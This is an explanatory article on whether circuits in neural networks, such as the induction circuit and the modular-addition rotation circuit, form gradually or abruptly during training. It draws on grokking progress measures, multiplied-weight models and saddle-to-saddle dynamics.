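# Do neural network circuits form gradually or all at once during training?

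## What it means for a circuit to form gradually or all at once

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how far the predictions fall short. At each training step, back-propagation computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

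Researchers have found circuits in trained neural networks. A circuit is a set of parts, such as attention heads, neurons or individual weights, that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablation, which means removing or disabling it and measuring how much performance the network loses. Removing one part often eliminates most of the network's ability to do the computation, because the other parts depend on its output.

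Networks learn circuits with several interacting parts, which is odd given how training works. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the loss now, and it cannot strengthen a part in anticipation of the rest. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in an appendix to *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. (In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones only much later, often abruptly.) They wrote that an algorithm is "a fundamentally discrete thing", whose steps each make sense only if the others are present, whereas training is continuous. One might therefore have expected networks to learn only things that resemble linear regression, where each weight improves the result a little by itself.

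### The induction circuit

The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have occurred earlier in the text. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda said that the circuit appears in language models of every size he and his colleagues had studied, up to about 13 billion weights.

Suppose the name "Ada Okafor" appears in the opening lines of an article, and "Ada" appears again several paragraphs later. A good prediction for the next token is "Okafor" (treating each name as a single token). The usual circuit makes this prediction with two attention heads. Attention heads are parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each head copies information from some positions in the text to others, and its weights determine which positions it copies from.

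The previous-token head is in an earlier layer. It copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position of "Okafor" now contains the information that "Ada" came just before it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Ada", it compares a query formed from the current token with keys formed from the previous-token head's output at earlier positions. It attends to the match at "Okafor" and raises the predicted probability of that token.

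The induction head has no marks to match without the previous-token head, and those marks affect the prediction only through the induction head. This seems to imply, as Nanda and colleagues concluded, that before either head exists, no gradient encourages either to form.

Two facts qualify this. First, a previous-token head has some value by itself in ordinary text, as Nanda acknowledged on the podcast AXRP, because the last two tokens usually predict the next one better than the last token alone. Second, an untrained network has random weights, so every head already attends to something. A head that spreads its attention evenly over fifty earlier tokens passes on the previous token with one fiftieth of the total weight, mixed with the other forty-nine. An induction head that read this mixture might do very slightly better than none. Such a small reduction in loss from an incomplete circuit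 is partial credit, and much of the disagreement about how circuits form is about whether it exists and how large it is.

### Order, cause and suddenness

The phrases "gradually" and "all at once" run together several things that can vary separately.

The parts of a circuit can form in series or in parallel. In serial construction, training adds the parts one after another, and each improves performance when it arrives. In parallel construction, the parts develop during the same period, and performance improves noticeably only once all of them are present in some form. These are convenient labels more than established terms. Most papers speak of stages, phase transitions or hidden progress. For example, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes "developmental stages", and Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, writes of formation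 and phase transitions. When "serial" and "parallel" do appear, they tend to describe how a finished circuit runs. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* mentions "highly serial features whose components aren't independently useful", and *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* contrasts parallel programs with sequential ones. The induction circuit is serial in that sense because one head needs the other's output, but training doesn't necessarily build the heads one at a time.

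What moves the parts into place is a different matter. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data, and another sample would have given a somewhat different direction. The random part of the step is gradient noise. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, uses a standard approximation, valid for small steps, that separates the two influences:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2εΣ(θ)) dW

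Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The first term is drift, the steady movement towards lower loss. The second is random motion, where dW is a random kick, Σ describes how the noise is distributed over the weights, and ε sets its strength. Drift builds up the parts of an incomplete circuit if they already lower the loss. Otherwise drift has no effect on them, and only the noise can bring them together.

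Gradient descent can assemble a circuit even when no part works alone. Suppose the two heads have strengths a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the circuit's benefit is a × b. With a = 1 and b = 0, the benefit is zero, which is what an ablation would find. With both strengths at 0.1, the benefit is 0.01, and increasing either strength raises it, so gradient descent increases both. Each strength's gradient is proportional to the other strength, so the heads grow together, slowly at first and then faster. An ablation removes one part completely, so it cannot rule out that weak versions of all the parts are useful together.

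Whether a change looks sudden depends on what is measured. In a phase change, performance barely moves during a plateau, then improves rapidly and levels off. But performance can jump while the weights change steadily. Accuracy, for instance, measures only whether the network's top prediction is right. The probability of the right token can climb from 1 per cent to 40 per cent without affecting accuracy if a wrong token stays at 45 per cent. To see what happens during the plateau, researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and look inside them for a progress measure, a quantity that changes steadily while performance on the task still looks flat.

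Nanda suspects that most circuits form in phase changes, with the circuit itself going from absent to present fairly quickly. In the AXRP interview he called this a toy hypothesis and said that few people had checked it. Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the scale of the plot. A change that takes 1,000 steps looks abrupt on a plot of 100,000 steps and gradual on a plot of 3,000, but in both cases it consists of many small updates.

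### Evolution, lottery tickets and random walks

Nanda and colleagues listed three possible answers to the puzzle, one of which is an analogy with the evolution of the eye. The parts of an eye are useful only in combination, yet eyes evolved, plausibly because a light-detecting membrane was of some use by itself and later parts, such as the lens, built on it. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head would similarly form first, because it slightly improves ordinary prediction by itself. Even a crude induction head could then use its output, so the gradient towards a better one would be strong from the start. On this account, the parts form one after another and there is no real paradox. The account cannot be complete, though, because networks also learn to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where a previous-token head has no value by itself.

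Nanda and colleagues favoured an explanation called lottery tickets. On this view, each layer of an untrained network contains many faint partial circuits superimposed on one another. Most are useless, and the gradients that act on them average out to zero. A few would reduce the loss if they were stronger, and their gradients have a small consistent component under a lot of noise. Over time the consistent component outgrows the noise, because a steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent random pushes add up only in proportion to its square root. If the push is one unit per step and the noise is ten, the noise hides the push in any single step, but after 10,000 steps the push has contributed 10,000 units and the noise roughly 1,000.

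As each part improves, the others become more useful, so all the gradients increase together. This is why Nanda and colleagues expected a phase change at the end of a slow build-up. In the interview, Nanda also used this idea to predict that inserting a finished induction head into a network at the start of training should make the previous-token head form easily, and that inserting a finished previous-token head should do the same for the induction head.

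The lottery-ticket name, which comes from a 2018 paper by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, is not a good fit. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that their experiments showed something much weaker. As he recalled, they trained a network, kept only the weights that ended up largest, reset these to their initial values, and found that the reduced network trained well by itself. This does not show that training merely uncovers a circuit that was there from the start, since the other weights also influence the gradients. Nanda conceded that he had not read Frankle and Carbin's work properly when he wrote the first version of his own paper. He added that their work concerns individual weights, whereas the relevant objects in a transformer are directions that involve many weights. Filan found the idea more plausible in that form. The objection does not undermine the claim that training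 amplifies weak partial circuits, because that claim does not depend on the lottery-ticket experiments.

The remaining candidate is a random walk, in which the weights drift until they happen to form a partial previous-token head and a partial induction head that work together a little, and the gradient then completes the circuit. Nanda and colleagues thought this insufficient by itself, because an induction circuit occupies a small region in the space of possible weights, which a random search is unlikely to hit, and because they had measured internal progress in another task, modular addition, well before the results improved.

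Dong has since given chance a much larger role. In this account, a capability appears when the last missing parts of its circuit align in a single random attempt, and "getting all but one right is worth nothing". If each missing part independently falls into place with probability p in a given attempt, all K parts do so together with probability p^K. For p = 0.1, that is one attempt in ten for one part and one in a thousand for three. Dong writes the same relation as a rate proportional to e^(−βK), where β measures how sharply each additional part lowers the rate. The theory applies only to the step that delays the whole process. Dong accepts that parts form earlier, in stages, if they are useful on their own, so the evolutionary account could still describe how those parts form.

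The explanations imply different experimental results. The last column of the table covers random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Nanda and colleagues did not discuss seeds in this context, so these entries are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Explanation | Order of the parts | Inside the network during the plateau | Formation times across random seeds |
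|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Serial, with the independently useful part first in nearly every run | Some parts already complete, each having reduced the loss on something | Fairly similar |
| Lottery tickets | Parallel | Slow growth in all parts, gathering speed | Moderate differences, traceable to the initial weights |
| Random walk | No fixed order until the parts meet by chance, then completion together | Fluctuation without a trend | Very unequal, with many short waits and a few very long ones |

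The evolutionary row needs a qualification, because evolution can also look like hidden progress when only one task is measured. While the previous-token head forms, performance on repeated sequences stays flat, but the overall loss would show improvement because the head already helps with other predictions. Measuring hidden progress therefore does not by itself distinguish evolution from lottery tickets. That also requires knowing whether the early part had another use.

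Comparing runs with different random seeds is a sharper test of the random walk. If formation depends on a rare chance event, a network that has trained for 20,000 steps without forming the circuit is no more likely to form it in the next 1,000 steps than one that has just begun. Waiting times across runs then follow an exponential distribution. With an average wait of 10,000 steps, about one run in ten would form the circuit within the first 1,000 steps, and about one in twenty would still lack it after 30,000.

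Under amplification, formation time varies less between runs, at least for a circuit with two parts. The parts' strengths grow by a roughly constant factor per unit of time, so a run that starts with parts half as strong is only one doubling behind, which is a delay of a tenth if formation normally takes ten doublings. It should also be possible to reshuffle the data while keeping the initial weights fixed. The circuit would then form at about the same time under amplification, but at a new random time for each reshuffling under a random walk.

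A circuit may well form through a mix of these mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues suspected that all three contribute, and gave the example of a head with nearly uniform attention that drifts by chance towards attending slightly more to the previous token. Gradient descent could then strengthen that tendency. The timing of such a circuit's formation would be partly random, and its measurable progress would begin only part of the way through the plateau.

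## Multiplied weights: a simple model in which all parts grow together

The example of two heads whose benefit is a × b has an exact solution, and the same equations cover any number of parts. Suppose a network's output is the product of K weights, u = w₁w₂⋯w_K, and the correct output is 1. The loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_K)²

Each weight is one part of a K-part circuit. The simplest way to follow training is gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss. Differentiating L gives

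dwᵢ/dt = (1 − u) × (the product of all the other weights)

The first factor is the remaining error, which stays close to 1 until the circuit begins to work. The second factor causes the plateau. If all four weights equal 0.01, each grows at a rate of 0.01³, or one millionth. If two or more weights are exactly zero, every gradient is zero and training never starts, as in the puzzle about the induction circuit. Random initial weights avoid this.

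Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for deep linear networks, whose layers do nothing except multiply their input by a matrix. If all K weights start equal, they stay equal, and a single equation describes them:

dw/dt = w^(K−1) × (1 − w^K)

The table gives the solutions. In the second and third columns, every weight starts at 0.01. In the last column, the product starts at 0.0001 regardless of the number of weights, so that products of more weights do not start smaller.

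| Number of weights | Time until the product reaches 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 | Time until 0.5 if the product starts at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.20 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 | 2.01 | 21 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.80 | 50 |

With one weight, u = 1 − 0.99e^(−t). The loss falls fastest at the very beginning, so there is no plateau. With two weights, u = 1/(1 + 9,999e^(−2t)), which is an S-shaped curve. Each weight first grows exponentially, and the wait is approximately ln(1/w₀), where w₀ is the initial weight. With three or more, growth is faster than exponential, because the growth rate itself rises as the weights grow. The time needed to reach a weight w is the integral of 1/(w^(K−1)(1 − w^K)), and nearly all of it accumulates while w is small. The wait is therefore approximately

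1 / ((K − 2) × w₀^(K−2))

This gives 100 for three weights, 5,000 for four and about 333,000 for five. For gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, the wait is about 460 steps with two weights and 500,000 with four. The rise takes about 200 steps in both cases.

The weights grow steadily during the plateau. In the three-weight model, each weight has grown tenfold by t = 90, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499. The product passes 10 per cent of its target at about t = 98 and 90 per cent at about t = 100. Someone watching only the loss would see little change for about 98 per cent of the run, whereas the size of the weights would be a good progress measure throughout.

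### Unequal starts

In this model, halving the initial weights delays a two-part circuit only slightly, but it doubles the wait for a three-part circuit and quadruples it for a four-part one. Because the random seed sets the initial weights, formation times can vary a good deal between seeds even if training doesn't find the circuit by chance. Reshuffling the data while keeping the initial weights fixed is still a clean test of whether chance plays a role.

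The wait is much shorter if one part already exists. If one of two weights starts at 1 and the other at 0, the product reaches one half at about t = 0.6 instead of 4.6. Nanda predicted this effect for a network that starts training with one finished head of the induction circuit. If one of three weights starts at 1 and the other two at 0.01, the wait falls from 99 to about 4.4. A part that has formed because it is useful for something else therefore leaves one fewer factor to learn. The evolutionary and multiplicative accounts are compatible in this respect, because forming one part first can make the remaining parts grow together much faster.

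The signs of the starting weights also matter. Two weights that start at 0.01 and −0.01 push each other towards zero and stay there. This happens only if they are exactly equal in size and opposite in sign. If they start at 0.01 and −0.009, the smaller weight changes sign and the product reaches one half at about t = 7.6.

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proved that with standard random initial weights, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of weights multiplied. The average size of these weights is below 1, so the product of many of them is tiny. For Gaussian weights the average size is just under 0.8, and the product of twenty has an average size of about 0.01. In experiments with 25 × 25 matrices in place of single weights, Shamir found signs of the same exponential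 growth for some ways of choosing the initial weights.

The wait is long because the product of the weights starts very small, as it easily does when a circuit needs many parts and none has formed. Depth alone does not cause a long wait. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers to classify handwritten digits, choosing initial weights so that successive layers lined up with one another. The number of training steps levelled off as they added layers.

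### From single weights to matrices

A part of a real network is usually a direction in a space with many dimensions, so it can be wrong in more ways than being too small. The smallest model of this has a target matrix abᵀ, which is the outer product of two fixed vectors a and b. Its entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. The network has to reproduce this matrix with two vectors of its own, x and y. Under squared error, up to a constant factor in the speed,

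dx/dt = (b·y)a − |y|²x

and the equation for y has the same form with the roles exchanged. The first term pulls x towards its target a, with a strength that depends on how far y already points along b. The second shrinks x, because most of what x and y produce at the start is wrong. In 100 dimensions, only about 1 per cent of a random vector's squared length lies along any given target.

The loss curve therefore has two drops. The first happens immediately, as the random initial guess decays, and involves almost no learning of the target, so an early improvement in loss does not show that the circuit has begun to work. The loss then plateaus while the small correct portions of x and y amplify each other, and finally falls along the S-shaped curve.

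The plateau and the drop that follows it depend on the target's rank, the number of independent directions in its matrix. A target of rank 1 is a single outer product, and one of rank 10 is a sum of ten. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, targets of rank 1 and rank 10 both produce the plateau and the second drop, and the plateau is longer at rank 10. At the full rank of 100 the plateau vanishes, and after the initial decay the loss declines smoothly as a power law. This is because a full set of random vectors spans the whole space, so every target direction has a useful gradient from the beginning. The directions are also completed at different times, so the loss doesn't drop all at once. Multiplied weights therefore produce a plateau only if the circuit occupies a small share of the available directions.

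An attention head multiplies four matrices. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. When a simplified head of rank 2 is trained directly to match a target head, its loss again plateaus and then drops suddenly. This version omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, and its loss function is artificial. It also has the sign problem. If the query and key pair has the wrong sign, the gradient pushes the value and output pair away from the target until the signs agree.

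Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the product model, which has no noise, Adam takes steps of roughly full size even when the gradient is one millionth. At a step size of 0.001, every weight would grow from 0.01 to the required level in fewer than 1,000 steps, whether the product has two weights or four. The product would still rise late, because four weights of 0.4 multiply to only 0.026, but the very long waits calculated above would disappear. Adam helps less when gradients are noisy, because it then divides the small, consistent part of the gradient by the much larger size of the noise.

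Informal simulations of the matrix task gave less tidy results. With Adam, most of the pattern remained at low rank, but every full-rank run had a plateau, which plain gradient descent does not produce at full rank. A plausible reason is that Adam makes different vectors learn at similar speeds, so several first grow towards the same target and some must later turn away from it. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, produced two plateaus at rank 2 and left the full-rank curve largely unchanged. At rank 10, it was difficult to bring the loss to zero. With so few runs, the results support the general shape of the curve more than any prediction about the length of the plateau.

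### From one saddle point to the next

The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, but the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in others, as at a mountain pass. With two weights near zero, the loss is approximately ½ − w₁w₂, so it falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training that starts near a saddle point is slow at first because the gradient is small, and it speeds up as the weights move away. With three or more weights, the surface around zero is even flatter, which is why the waits are much longer.

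A network that has several things to learn can pass near a series of saddle points, with a plateau at each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved a version of it for a simplified transformer in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. The output of the networks they considered depends on many pairwise products uᵢvᵢ, all of which start at a small scale α. While the network stays near a saddle point, each pair grows exponentially at its own rate, given by how much a larger product would reduce the loss. One pair reaches a noticeable size first. The loss then drops quickly while the active weights settle, which brings the network to the next saddle point. Because part of the error is gone, the remaining pairs have different gradients, and they grow at new rates until another pair reaches a noticeable size.

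Each stage takes a time proportional to log(1/α) and adds at most one product. The drop takes a time that does not depend on α, so its share of the stage approaches zero as α shrinks. For attention heads, each added product raises the rank of either the query-key matrix or the value-output matrix of a single head by one. The two weights in a product therefore grow together within a stage, and the products are added one after another.

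The proof needs strong assumptions. The attention matrices must be diagonal, which reduces each to a list of numbers, and the initial weights must be very small. The activation functions must be smooth, training must follow gradient flow, and no two pairs may reach a noticeable size at the same moment. The theorem also excludes losses with exponential-like tails, such as cross-entropy, for which the weights may grow without limit.

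Boix-Adserà and colleagues then ran experiments without these restrictions. They trained image transformers on three standard datasets and GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text, using Adam and cross-entropy. They measured the stable rank of the change in each head's matrices since the start of training, a smooth estimate of how many directions the change involves. It rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the initial matrices. In an image model, smaller initial weights made the pattern clearer. This supports the idea that training adds structure a little at a time. However, the theory predicts separate jumps that each add one unit, and a gradually rising average across heads is weaker evidence for it than those jumps would be.

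How small the initial weights must be for products to form one after the other depends on how many weights are multiplied together. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) works out the conditions for two products. Suppose their targets are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger must be 90 per cent complete before the weaker reaches 10 per cent. By the paper's equations, weights multiplied in pairs must start below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which no one would use in practice, while weights multiplied in threes can start as high as 0.045. Unless the targets differ a lot in strength, clean stages are therefore much more plausible for circuits with three or more multiplied parts than for circuits with two.

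*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account from transformers to a broad class of networks. The unit of structure is a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, depending on the network. If a network with two heads has reached the lowest loss two heads can achieve, adding a third head with zero weights leaves its function unchanged and its gradient at zero. But the third head could usually reduce the loss if it had the right weights, so the best solution of the small network is a saddle point of the larger one. A head whose weights are exactly zero stays at zero during training, so a network with many nearly inactive heads behaves for a long time like one with few heads.

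Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why one unit of structure gets ahead of the rest. In linear networks, the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs in the data grows fastest, in all neurons at once. In linear attention, which omits the softmax, which head grows fastest depends on the initial weights, similar to the lottery-ticket explanation. A head's growth there roughly follows the equation dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly larger grows faster and its lead widens. If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1.

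Zhang and colleagues used simulations to check the different results that the two mechanisms imply. Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, because the best random starts then lie closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network made little difference. Giving all the relationships in the data equal strength removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened them in linear attention.

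Not all networks learn in stages. Large random initial weights generally give smooth learning, and networks with the tanh activation function need not move from saddle point to saddle point even if their initial weights are small. The part of the theory that describes motion between saddle points covers only two-layer networks and rests partly on heuristic arguments. It does not yet predict which layers of a deep transformer would gain a unit at each stage, a gap that matters for the induction circuit, which needs heads in two layers.

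The factors in a product can also grow one after another, when some of them reduce the loss without the rest. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses an attention model with small initial weights and finds that the weights outside the query and key matrices grow first, into a structure of rank 1, while the query and key weights stay near their initial size. The product rule explains this order. A head with untrained query and key weights spreads its attention almost evenly, and the other weights can already reduce the loss by using that average. Growing the query and key weights helps only once there is something useful to select.

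When a layer has several heads, they can start by learning the same thing. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which keeps the softmax, all the heads first learn a shared component along the easiest direction in the data, then diverge more slowly. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar change, in which heads first compete for the dominant attention pattern and then learn others one after another. In both cases, existing heads are also settling into different roles during the plateau before a new head specialises.

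### Noise and search

The product model is deterministic, so it produces the same long plateau and sudden drop every time it starts from the same weights. A curve of this shape is therefore not evidence that training found the circuit by chance, since a weak gradient that strengthens itself also produces it. The model contains no gradient noise, so it does not show that chance is irrelevant in real networks.

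In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the noise that comes from training on random samples. In their simulations, networks trained with this noise learned the same features in the same order as networks trained without it, but usually took longer. Their equations suggest why the noise didn't speed up learning. When the training labels contain no errors, the random changes to a product of two weights are proportional to both the product and the remaining error. These changes are largest when the product is halfway to its final value and almost disappear when it is near zero, so they do little to help it grow away from zero.

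The derivation of that result assumes idealised inputs, very small steps, and layers that stay equally strong and aligned with one another, although the main patterns still appeared in experiments where the last two conditions did not fully hold. In a language model, but not in a linear network, noise from the many other things being learned at the same time can move the weights of an unfinished circuit even when the circuit itself contributes nothing.

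The product model's larger omission is the search for parts that belong together. It has no wrong weights to combine. Even in the matrix version, the gradient on x always has a component along the target, and only its strength or sign can be wrong. A transformer has many heads, and an induction head must read the same directions that a particular previous-token head writes. A three-part version of the product model still reproduces the formation of induction heads in small transformers quite well, so the search may be easy in that case. It is much harder in sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few of many inputs and looking at any one input alone doesn't reveal whether it matters.

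## Modular addition: steady internal progress before a sudden result

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Small transformers reliably grok this task. Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished circuit in enough detail to measure how much of it existed at earlier checkpoints.

Nanda and colleagues' main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30 per cent) and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs, so it was also one epoch, a complete pass through the training data.

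The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step (here 0.1 per cent). A weight stays large only if gradient updates keep offsetting this shrinkage. The network soon answered almost all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on pairs left out of training stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

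### Addition as rotation

The circuit represents each number as an angle, and adding angles wraps around after a full turn, as modular addition requires. On a circle divided into 113 equal steps of about 3.19 degrees, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. Their sum is 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7.

The network does this in three steps. The embedding, a table that turns each number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using identities such as

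cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

where x and y are the two angles. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer. A candidate's score is the cosine of the difference, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the candidate is correct.

With one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, the number n sits k × n steps around the circle. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Its total is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four runs with other random seeds learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, most of them different.

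Each frequency is a small circuit whose embedding, multiplication and output weights are useless without one another, so the puzzle about the induction circuit applies here too. Ablations confirmed that the network relied on these circuits. Removing the key frequencies from the scores left the predictions no better than chance, while removing everything else reduced the test loss by 70 per cent.

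### Restricted loss and excluded loss

A network can also get the training pairs right by memorising them. The training loss doesn't show which method it is using, but the frequencies in its scores do. The scores for any one candidate answer form a table with an entry for each of the 12,769 pairs, and a Fourier transform rewrites that table as a sum of waves. The rotation circuit produces waves at only a few frequencies. Memorised answers lack this regularity, so their contribution is spread thinly over all the waves.

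Nanda and colleagues used this difference to define two progress measures. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only the waves that the finished circuit produces, plus a constant. This loss falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low while the network depends on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

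The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Total size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall | Falls slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls sharply |

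For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses changed little while the excluded loss rose smoothly. During this time, the network was moving from one way of answering the training pairs to another without getting noticeably better or worse at it.

Weight decay probably drives this change. Memorisation needs more weight for every additional pair, whereas the rotation circuit handles all pairs with the same weights. As weight decay shrinks the weights that store memorised answers, gradient descent restores the training loss with whichever solution needs the least weight, which is increasingly the circuit. Without weight decay, the network memorised the pairs and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no circuit formed. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

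The size of the task had the effect this explanation predicts. For addition modulo 401, 30 per cent of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, and networks generalised immediately. For addition modulo 53, it is only about 840 examples, which are easy to memorise. Those networks never generalised at the original weight decay, but they did when Nanda and colleagues made it five times stronger.

### Why the accuracy jumps late

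On an unseen pair, the circuit gives the right answer a high score, but the memorising weights still add an essentially random amount to every answer's score. Suppose the circuit raises the right answer's score by 5, and the random amounts have a standard deviation of 4. The largest of the 112 amounts added to wrong answers is typically about 10, so a wrong answer usually scores highest. If the random amounts shrink to a quarter of their size, the largest is about 2.5, and the right answer usually scores highest.

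Weight decay of 0.1 per cent per step shrinks a weight to a quarter of its size in about 1,400 steps if no gradient counteracts it. Scores that depend on the product of several such weights shrink faster. Steady decay can therefore turn very low accuracy into very high accuracy within a small part of a long training run.

Nanda and colleagues produced the same improvement in accuracy earlier by doing the cleanup themselves, keeping only the five key frequencies at checkpoints before the jump. The network already contained a circuit that generalised, but other weights were interfering with it.

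The circuit was still incomplete at epoch 9,400. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and it fell faster once the test loss began to drop. The circuit's own performance therefore also improved faster late in training, as one would expect if the effects of its parts multiply. The excluded loss changes more gradually because it measures how much the network uses the circuit on pairs it has already memorised, where even a weak circuit can partly replace memorisation.

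The long delay in grokking and the plateau before a circuit works are separate effects. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply only after a number of epochs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise produced the delay only with a small training set, 20 per cent of the pairs modulo 97. Limited data adds a period in which memorised answers hide the circuit, but the circuit would take time to form even with more data.

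### The case against a random walk

In 2022 Beren Millidge suggested that grokking is a random walk among many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. After memorisation, the gradient hardly distinguishes between these solutions, so noise would move the weights among them until they happened to reach one that also works on new pairs. If so, measurements inside the network should show no trend towards the final algorithm before the jump.

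The progress measures show such a trend for most of the plateau. The other four seeds had similar curves. All five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, although the later phases began at different times. These results are strong evidence against the idea that training is a search that succeeds by luck at around epoch 10,000.

These runs are weaker evidence about chance in general, because they contained no gradient noise. Every step used the whole training set, so apart from rounding errors, the initial weights and the choice of training pairs determined everything that followed. The weights could still have wandered irregularly, but the smooth curves show that they didn't. The experiment doesn't show what happens when training uses small random samples, when a random walk would be most likely.

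Both measures are also of little use for the first 1,400 epochs, when memorisation dominates them. Nanda has conceded that it is hard to tell whether a faint circuit was present from the start or the network found it by chance in the first 200 steps or so. The case against a random walk therefore covers how the circuit grew, but not how its first traces arose.

In a trained network, the numbers form a circle along the embedding's two main directions. Eric Michaud, who had also studied grokking, looked at the untrained embedding along the same two directions and found that the numbers already formed a rough circle. Training seems to have strengthened a pattern that the random weights happened to contain.

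Such a pattern is not surprising in itself, because the embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network has 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, and a random embedding of that size contains directions that produce a circle at any frequency. But training ended up using directions in which the circle was already visible, which fits the amplification of faint initial structure better than a search from scratch.

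### How one frequency wins

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed this amplification from the first training step. They trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's weights started as a random mixture of waves at all 11 possible frequencies, and by the end of training only one frequency remained in each neuron.

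At each frequency, a neuron's input and output weights each contain a wave with a size and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted sideways. The two waves are aligned when the output phase is twice the input phase, and D is how far the output phase is from that value. The waves grow at a speed that depends on cos D, while their phases rotate into alignment at a speed that depends on sin D. Growth is fastest when D is zero. At 90 degrees, the waves rotate without growing. Beyond 90 degrees, they shrink until the rotation brings D below 90 degrees.

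All the frequencies in a neuron develop at the same time and, while the weights are small, almost independently. The frequency that starts largest and best aligned speeds up first and comes to dominate the neuron. He et al. proved this for gradient flow, which has no noise, so the initial weights alone determine which frequency dominates. The proof covers the early stage of training with small initial weights, and it uses squaring as the activation instead of the usual ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

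Unlike in the model of multiplied weights, the parts here can be wrong as well as weak. Input and output weights that start out mismatched are useless or even harmful together, but the gradient rotates them until they match, so no chance event is needed to align them. This task makes alignment unusually easy because waves of the same frequency differ only in their phase, which means there is a continuous path from any mismatch to a match. An attention head that reads from the wrong earlier head may have no such path to the right one.

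### Lottery tickets taken from a grokked network

If training amplifies a favoured part of the initial network, giving that part a head start should help. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this on addition modulo 67 in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. They used Frankle and Carbin's procedure, retraining a reduced network that kept the largest 40 per cent of the original's weights.

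When Minegishi and colleagues chose the weights after the original network had generalised, the reduced network's test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as its training accuracy. Periodic patterns were visible in its weights by epoch 2,000, when the original network's weights still looked random. But when they chose the weights before about epoch 25,000, the reduced network did not generalise fully, and how well it generalised corresponded to the original network's test accuracy at the time of the choice.

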